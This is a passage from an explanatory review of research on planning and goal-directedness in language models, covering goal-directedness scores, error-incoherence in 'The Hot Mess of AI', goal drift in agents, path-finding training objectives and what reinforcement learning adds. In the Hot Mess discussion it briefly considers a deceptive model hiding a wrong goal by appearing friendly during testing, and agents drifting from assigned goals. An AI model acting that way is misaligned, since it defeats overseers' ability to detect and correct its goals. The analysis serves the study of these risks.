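The models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had gone through instruction tuning, which further trains a pretrained model to follow requests and can include reinforcement learning. Their planning might have come from that stage rather than from next-token prediction, so the researchers gave the "a" or "an" task to the base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned versions. But on the "is"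 or "are" task, only the tuned models reached high recall of "is", although the base models also got the numbers right.

This comparison covers only what the base models wrote. Maar and colleagues add causal evidence. Their interventions changed rhymes and articles in base models as well as tuned ones, though often less strongly in the base models. Together, these results make it likely that next-token prediction can produce short-range planning without reinforcement learning, and that larger models plan more reliably. Later training can strengthen this planning or extend it to other tasks.

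Larger models in a family usually have both more storage and more serial computation, so these comparisons can't show which matters more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn, and a model first exhausts simpler ways of improving its predictions. Next-token training may also do little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" as input for the next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

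These models plan a word or a sound, and the plan ends once they write that word. This differs from bringing about an outcome in the world, such as getting someone's financial records in order. The experiments with the wrong verb give slight evidence of how firmly a model keeps to its answer when something interferes. When the researchers supplied "is" although several animals remained, the smaller Qwen-3 models usually still gave the correct number. The 14B and 32B models, which were better at planning the verb, tended to write "1" to match it. In a similar test by Maar and colleagues, Gemma3 27B never made this change. The larger Qwen-3 models may simply have been more sensitive to grammar, but in this case better planning did not come with greater persistence in giving the right answer.

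## Whether larger models pursue goals more consistently

Larger models usually score higher, but greater ability alone could explain that. Everitt and colleagues turn their definition of goal-directedness into a score that takes ability into account.

### Performance relative to ability

Their formula for goal-directedness is

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the model's average result on the task, and R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random. R_able is the best average result that a system with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

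Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, which are 9, 8, 7 and 6 cm tall. The best tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 15 cm. The model has to estimate the heights from noisy measurements. One model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A second model also averages 16.2 cm, but it measures too poorly to do better, so it scores 1.

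In the experiments, a typical reading was off by 10% of the block's height, and a model could take unlimited readings. One task was the two-block tower. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible. In a harder version, the model had to build those towers while the environment randomly changed 20% of its actions and sometimes inserted distracting text from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, the model also wasn't given the heights.

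To estimate R_able, the researchers tested each component skill separately, such as measuring one block or building a specified arrangement. They then simulated a model that performed every component as well in the full task as it had in isolation. For the two-block tower, the simulation added the model's usual measuring errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks with the largest resulting heights.

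Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor arrangement. Conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

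The models ranked in much the same order for goal-directedness on all four tasks, and that order largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Ability was a poor guide to goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

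A low score can have other causes, such as training that taught a model to keep its answers short. The results also can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in their training and developers have not published most of the models' sizes. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

### An agent's map and its moves

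An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time.

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this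 association competed with the goal in the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

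This is suggestive, but a wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially on open grids, where two directions are often equally good. In mazes where only one move is ever right, the share of wrong moves that fit the map fell to 37.4%. Overall, more of the agent's moves fit the real grid (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%).

Other probes, used to look for plans, correctly predicted the model's next five moves in 7.3% of cases before it reasoned, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After it reasoned, the probes predicted the next move better but longer sequences worse. Interventions on single layers had no effect on the model's choice, so the causal evidence is much weaker than for the Sokoban network. The study also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether larger models pursue goals more consistently.

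### Whether a goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each would explain the same run. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. On their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a researcher's model of the agent fits its behaviour, not a property of the agent itself.

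They have a similar objection to looking inside the system. Two systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse could find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

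Everitt and colleagues avoid part of the problem by stating the goal in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that accounting for ability could also deal with some of their odd cases. Researchers who agree on the task and its components can calculate the same score, although Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different components could change it. Further experiments, such as replacing the cheese with other food, can rule out only the descriptions of a goal that somebody thinks to test.

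The classifier experiment is weaker evidence against the internal approach than it appears, because it compared weights across many networks, whereas Bush and colleagues intervened on the activations of a single one. But their interventions left open whether the Sokoban network's goal was "boxes on targets" or something that coincides with it. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about a system's ultimate goal, and matters less for whether a larger model makes fuller use of its abilities to reach a stated target.

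### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

If a model keeps failing in the same way, it might be pursuing the wrong goal. If it fails differently each time, it may not be pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these kinds of failure by splitting a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, each summed over all the questions. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

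On programming tasks, the researchers scored each software test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

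For multiple-choice questions, the study used a similar split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general exam questions (MMLU), repairing real software, and answering questions about the model's attitude to things like being disconnected.

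Errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions tended to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, at similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible, whichever model writes it. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, which is evidence against length itself as the cause.

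Averaging several answers reduced inconsistency more reliably. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is often impractical for agents, which can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, grouping MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models also made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size because bias fell faster than variance, though the trend was noisy.

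Results in other model families were mixed. In Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In Llama 3, it did not rise even in the hardest group. The paper also cites a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but the survey measured people's impressions rather than behaviour.

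### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a smooth valley. The height of the valley at a point x is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x has four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and A makes the valley much steeper in some directions than in others. The program repeatedly takes a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The transformers learned from 20,000 of the program's paths, predicting the digits of each step from the current position. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, starting each new step where its last one had ended.

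As networks grew larger, they ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The training examples all led to the same point, so the networks had no rival objective to learn. A small network that ends up in the wrong place may simply predict digits badly. RobertM (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias towards another goal. Variance in this experiment measured only the spread in results across different starting points, because the networks always wrote the most probable digit and so gave the same result each time from the same starting point.

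### What a larger share of inconsistent errors means

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* presents the results as evidence that advanced AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But a model can reach its target more often while its remaining errors become less consistent. In the programming example, raising the pass rate from 20% to 90% reduces the error, the bias and the variance, yet error-incoherence rises from 20% to 90%, because for a single pass-or-fail test it always equals the pass rate. High error-incoherence may therefore mean only that the model usually succeeds.

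RobertM makes a similar point with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all its error is inconsistent, but that doesn't show it would be safe. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. He also acknowledged that the measure is separate from a model's overall error and from the consistency of its successful attempts. The revised blog post accompanying the paper calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

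The measure also compares separate attempts, not consistency within an attempt. An agent that picked a wrong destination at random each time and then pursued it steadily would have high error-incoherence. A commenter who defends the paper argues that such an agent would be unstable, since it could lose track of its choice and pick another destination. The commenter adds that a highly capable system with one wrong objective should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that scenario. RobertM answers that a deceptive system could look inconsistent but friendly during testing. The experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because they used tasks with known correct answers and did not test for hidden goals.

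### Consistency over longer tasks

Tests of agents that act over many steps show more directly whether a model keeps to its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) placed models in a simulated stock market and measured how far they strayed from an assigned goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it well for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Most of the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) resisted pressure to abandon the goal, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

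More capable agents don't always behave more predictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were generally more robust, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent from one run to the next. Larger models may be able to solve a task in more ways, so their runs could vary without weaker pursuit of the goal. Consistent agents can also fail. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that behaved consistently on hard questions gave answers scored as wrong in 52 of 61 cases, although strict scoring accounts for some of these.

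Recent models still have trouble when circumstances change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained added hazards. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% on the versions with hazards. The strongest models became less consistent between attempts, but for every model tested four times, more of the decline came from tasks it could no longer solve than from tasks it solved only sometimes. This comparison ranks models by performance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

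The clearest evidence about size comes from comparing models within the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models reach a specified target more often, and their errors tend to become more consistent on easy questions but not reliably on hard ones. These results don't establish that larger models use their abilities more fully or carry a goal from one task to another. Measuring how fully they use their abilities would require applying Everitt and colleagues' ratio to models that differ only in size.

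## Learning to predict and learning from outcomes in path-finding tasks

Models in the same family usually share a training objective, so comparing small and large ones reveals little about the objective's effect. In small path-finding tasks, researchers can keep the network the same and change only the objective.

### Why next-token training fails on path-star graphs

In the path-star task, each prompt contains a new graph, and the network must write the path from the root to a named endpoint. Suppose the arms are R→A→B→C and R→X→Y→Z, and the endpoint is C. Next-token training splits the correct path into three separate predictions, one each for A, B and C.

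| True path so far | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| R | A | tracing the arm that ends at C |
| R, A | B | the edge A→B |
| R, A, B | C | the edge B→C |

During training, the network always receives the true path so far, a practice called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict every node after A by finding the edge in the prompt that leads from the previous node and copying the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

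The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. A network that had to work out the whole path at once could learn in stages, first that B comes before C, then that A comes before B. Once it can copy B and C from single edges, it gains nothing from learning these stages. Only predicting A still requires tracing the path back, and that prediction improves only when every step is right. If a trace has four steps and the network could perform any of ten operations at each, only one of 10,000 combinations helps. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that the remaining problem is at least as hard as parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard for networks to learn because changing any digit changes the answer.

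Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba networks to fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, the networks chose the right arm about one time in d, no better than guessing. When given a random first node, they almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it didn't lead to the named endpoint. Accuracy rose sharply when the networks had to write the path in reverse, because each node then follows from a single edge. The networks could therefore learn the necessary steps.

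Adding data doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained networks on 100 million freshly generated examples, and they still failed on nine-node graphs. But several small changes to the training examples made the task learnable with next-token prediction. Frydenlund hid parts of the true path, mixed graphs with arms of different lengths, or named a node partway along an arm instead of its endpoint. Each change gives the network a shorter piece of the trace to learn, but none kept working as the graphs grew.

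Frydenlund argues that the difficulty lies in following an arm from one end to the other, rather than in planning. In one experiment, networks correctly named the first node of an arm but couldn't connect it to that arm's endpoint, although this involves no choice between arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would affect tasks such as writing stories, but they didn't test this. Their experiments show that next-token training can fail on a simple planning task, which is compatible with the same kind of training producing language models that plan rhymes. The failure also depends on the graph being in the prompt, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that networks could solve much larger path-star graphs that the networks had memorised.

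### Predicting several tokens ahead

Huang and colleagues compared next-token prediction with multi-token prediction, in which a network predicts several future tokens at once. For a sequence x₁, …, x_T, the two training losses are

L_next = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L_multi = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

In the second formula, m runs from 1 to k, the number of tokens to predict. Each pₘ comes from a separate output layer, or head, and the heads share the rest of the network. With k = 3 in the example above, the network has to predict A, B and C after seeing only R, so it can't copy B from the edge that starts at A. After training, the researchers used only the first head and generated one token at a time, so any improvement came from what the shared layers had learned.

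On graphs with two arms of five nodes each, a network with 16 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with k = 2 and 500,000 training examples. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at chance (50%). Adding examples or parameters did not help because the objective gave the network too little signal to learn from.

To find out why the extra prediction helps, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers. One of their prompts lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the endpoint 0 and the root 3:

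3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The correct next node is 6. At the last position, the first layer copies the endpoint, 0, from one position back. The second layer then finds 0 in the edge list. At that position, the first layer has also copied 6 from one position back, so the network outputs 6. This backward-tracing procedure relies on the first layer learning to copy from one position back.

The first layer learns to do this through the second head. In the simplified network, that head reads only the first layer's output and must predict the endpoint, which always comes immediately before the root in the prompt. With next-token prediction, the first layer learns only through the second layer, which initially spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The correct middle node can be anywhere in the edge list, but it is never immediately before the root. Next-token training therefore pushes the first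 layer away from attending one position back, which the procedure requires it to do.

The proofs cover graphs with two arms and three nodes on each path, with the network's first layer trained before its second. They establish only that the network finds the middle node. An ordinary eight-layer transformer showed the same contrast on graphs with five arms. When trained with next-token prediction, it was right on 97% of the training graphs but only 20% of new ones. When trained with three-token prediction, it was right on all the training graphs and all the new ones, and it attended mainly to the endpoint when choosing the first node.

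Next-token training did better when Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a small binary tree. Every step now involved a choice between branches, so the model could no longer infer the next node from the true path so far. Accuracy rose with more data or parameters, although multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. More capacity can therefore help next-token training when later steps also require looking ahead. But the researchers warn that the larger networks may have memorised every possible tree of this size, so the improvement isn't clear evidence of planning.

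They also tested two harder puzzles. In Countdown, where the network combines given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60.3% to 64.9%. In 3-SAT, where it must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Multi-token prediction doesn't always work, even on path-star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network with four heads failed on graphs with five arms, but one that also learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a transformer so that a small extra network could predict its next activations from its current ones and the next token. With 200,000 examples, the transformer solved nearly all graphs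 with up to seven arms, while multi-token prediction failed on some of the same graph types. Huang and colleagues had used a million examples for their five-arm graphs, which may explain part of the difference.

Another approach keeps next-token prediction but changes the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes adding a later stretch of the path to the training examples as a subgoal, which strengthens the training signal for the early choice. A network can therefore learn this kind of planning from correct examples, without reinforcement learning, if its predictions depend on where the path leads.

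### Imitating paths and reinforcing successful ones

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a fixed graph. The network had to learn the graph's edges from example paths, without being given a list of them. On the main graph, which had 100 nodes, the researchers trained the network on about 20% of the pairs of nodes connected by a path and tested it on the rest.

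The network was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. To analyse it, Wang and colleagues assumed that its output depends only on the target and the current node, regardless of how it reached that node. The network's attention went mostly to the target, which roughly fits the assumption.

Under this assumption, they proved that fully optimised fine-tuning gives

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σₖ′ N(i, j, k′)

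Here i is the target, j is the current node and k is a possible next node. N(i, j, k) is the number of times this combination occurs in the training paths. The network thus reproduces the frequencies in its data. If no training path heads for i from j, the theorem allows any output. *ALPINE* (2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of task, found that next-token training doesn't teach a network connections that it could infer only by joining separate paths.

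Wang and colleagues then examined policy gradient, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The network generates a path and receives a reward R of 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 if it isn't. The loss for a path is

L = −R Σ log P(next node | target, current node)

where the sum runs over the steps of the path. With R = 0, the loss is zero and the path has no effect. With R = 1, this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Each update is therefore the same as fine-tuning on the correct paths that the network has just generated.

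Consider a graph with four nodes and the edges S→A, S→B, A→T and B→T. The fine-tuning data contain only the path S, A, T, repeated ten times. Perfect fine-tuning would always choose A from S, but suppose training stops while the network still chooses B 2% of the time. At B, it has no examples to follow, so suppose it goes to T half the time and tries to go to A, where there is no edge, the other half. A thousand attempts might then produce these results:

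| Path | Attempts | Reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, T | 980 | 1 | repeats the original example |
| S, B, T | 10 | 1 | adds a new route |
| S, B, A, T | 10 | 0 | none |

The ten new paths, found through exploration, teach the network to go from B to T. Further fine-tuning on the original data could not supply this example, because the move never appeared there. Since the network's output depends only on the target and the current node, it can now also answer a question that starts at B, even though it was not trained on that question.

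The experiments are consistent with this explanation. On the 100-node graph, more fine-tuning on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy gradient raised it from the same starting point. Both methods trained the model on correct paths, but the model kept generating new ones only during policy gradient training.

Rewards can also change the proportions of training examples without adding new kinds of examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows this for parity. Suppose 10% of a model's answers include correct written steps, and the other 90% are short guesses that are right half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share with written steps rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. The first round of reinforcement learning is equivalent to next-token training on this new mixture.

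### Loss of alternative routes

In the four-node example, the successful attempts include 10 paths through B and 980 through A. A network that fitted these frequencies exactly would choose B about 1% of the time, down from 2%, even though it has learned how to continue from B.

This narrowing continues even when both routes always succeed. If one batch happens to contain more paths through A, the update makes A more likely in the next batch, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. Once B's share has fallen to 10%, a batch of ten attempts has a 35% chance of containing no path through B. Actual updates are smaller than those needed to fit each batch exactly, so the drift is slower, but Wang and colleagues proved that the network moves further from an even choice on average. In their experiments, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and eventually produced only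 one path for each pair. Training beyond that point lowered accuracy on new pairs.

A common remedy is to penalise the network for moving away from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength λ, the probabilities settle where

P(k) ∝ P_start(k) × exp(s(k)/λ)

for every move that keeps a nonzero probability. Here s(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out to be correct. Suppose the starting network chooses A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and an impossible jump straight to T with 0.1. If both real routes always succeed and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.77, 0.22 and 0.01. Both routes survive in their original proportions. With λ = 2, the impossible jump keeps a probability of 0.06. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also more of the original errors.

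Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward from each move, assuming the best moves afterwards. The estimate for moving from j to k with target i is Q(i, j, k), and training adjusts it towards

reward for the move + maxₖ′ Q(i, k, k′)

If only a correct complete path earns a reward, this method can penalize the wrong move. Suppose the network produces the path S, A, B, T, which fails because A→B isn't an edge. The move from A to B earns no immediate reward, so its estimate becomes the best value available at B. The legal move from S to B gets the same estimate. The failure affects only the estimate for the last move, B→T, which was correct. The network can't distinguish reaching B by a legal move from reaching it by an illegal one, because its output at B doesn't depend on how it got there.

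Wang and colleagues proved that if this training settles while the network keeps trying every move, all moves except those directly to the target end up with the same value for that target. The values then don't help in choosing a route. In the experiment, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

Rewarding individual steps solves this problem. The researchers gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for every move along an edge that doesn't exist. The estimate for a move then approaches 1 if the edge exists and leads towards the target. For other moves, it approaches 0 or −1. In the four-node graph, the moves from S to A and from S to B both approach 1, so training doesn't favor one over the other. The network can also learn from paths that an earlier version of it generated.

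On the random graph, Q-learning with step rewards was more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient. But the network received feedback only on complete paths with policy gradient, while the step rewards in Q-learning showed which individual moves were illegal. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the step rewards rather than from Q-learning itself.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways. They treated each arrangement as a node and drew an edge wherever one move turns one arrangement into another. The network failed to learn some of the rarer moves with fine-tuning, learned the moves better with policy gradient, and learned almost all of them with Q-learning. It had trained on every pair of arrangements, so the experiment measured how well it learned the graph but didn't test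 it on new problems.

The theorems don't show that reinforcement learning would solve path-star graphs given in a prompt. Their main assumption fails there because the right move depends on the edges in that prompt as well as on the target and current node. The theorems also don't concern a lasting goal, since each question names its own target.

### Outcome rewards need some early success

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies outcome rewards in a task where every prompt contains a new graph. The graph consists of two separate chains, and the network must name the last node of the chain that contains a given starting node. It can write intermediate nodes before answering, but the reward depends only on the final answer. Wandering back and forth along the right chain would therefore earn as much as following it directly.

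The researchers proved that policy gradient trains a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly if enough training examples start near the end. This method then also works from starting points further away. The proof assumes that the network is already slightly more likely to move forwards than backwards, which pretraining might achieve.

When every example starts far from the end, learning time grows exponentially with the length of the chains. An untrained network sometimes jumps to an unrelated node, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about the earlier moves. If the network jumps on 10% of its steps, it has a 73% chance of completing three steps without a jump, but only a 0.003% chance of completing 100.

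Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained language model with about 3 billion parameters. They used arithmetic puzzles in which equations define some variables in terms of others, and again rewarded final answers. The model solved 52.9% of puzzles at difficulty 15 after training only at that level, but 96.2% after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15. It solved 91.6% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 10, which included no puzzles as hard as the test puzzles. Training only on very easy puzzles also failed.

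## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model already solves many problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning could make those occasional successes more frequent, or it could lead the model to solutions it would never have produced before. Either would raise test scores, so a higher score doesn't show which happened. Most of the research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem.

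### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Researchers try to separate the two effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts were correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

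RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model has a 10% chance of solving each. RL raises its chance on problem A to 90% but lowers its chance on problem B to zero.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 52% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The problems that an RL model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve.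 This narrowing resembles the loss of alternative routes that Wang and colleagues proved for policy gradient in path-finding.

With enough attempts, a base model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

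In the same study, imitating a stronger model had a different effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

Whether RL has added an ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows the base model, and pass@k has no natural limit on that number. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a one in 10,000 chance of solving it on each attempt, and given enough attempts even random text would contain the answer. But a solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check the answers.

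### Where in a response the gain arises

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a response the improvement arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ran the base and RL models side by side on the same text. The base model wrote the response except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case they used the RL model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens.

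| How the researchers produced the response | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The tokens borrowed from the RL model recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% interval: 77% to 109%). The RL model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing that single word recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the rest depended on the RL model's later choices, since using the base model's own top choice in the same places helped much less.

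The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote alone. At that length, 4% is about 250 tokens per response, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Each of these tokens also changes the text that the base model continues from.

Some of the borrowed tokens start a check. In one successful response, the base model had added up a total, the RL model supplied the word "Wait", and the next sentence checked for double counting. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5%, so a check seems to help only at the right moment. Words like "Alright" and "Wait" also made up under 3% of the replacements in 38 successful responses to problems that the base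 model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that RL merely strengthens the base model's existing preferences. They used a sampling method that favours whole responses with high probability under the base model. It improved results on an easier mathematics test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. This counts against the simplest form of the idea, though not decisively, because the responses often became repetitive or reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

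With 256 attempts, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The RL model's choices can therefore be useful without the loss of variety that usually comes with them. However, the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the combination runs two models at every step. The result also doesn't establish that RL created solutions the base model could never have found.

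*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how RL changed the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short period of RL mainly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% achieved by RL. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so most of the gain from this short training came from presenting answers in a form the grader could recognise. Over another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning.

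### Finishing in time and being right more often

A model scores nothing if it reaches its token limit before answering, even if its reasoning is sound so far. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them had started from models that already wrote long chains of thought. Leaving aside problems that only one of the two models can solve, the change in pass@1 has two parts:

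Finishing = (finished_RL − finished_base) × correct_RL

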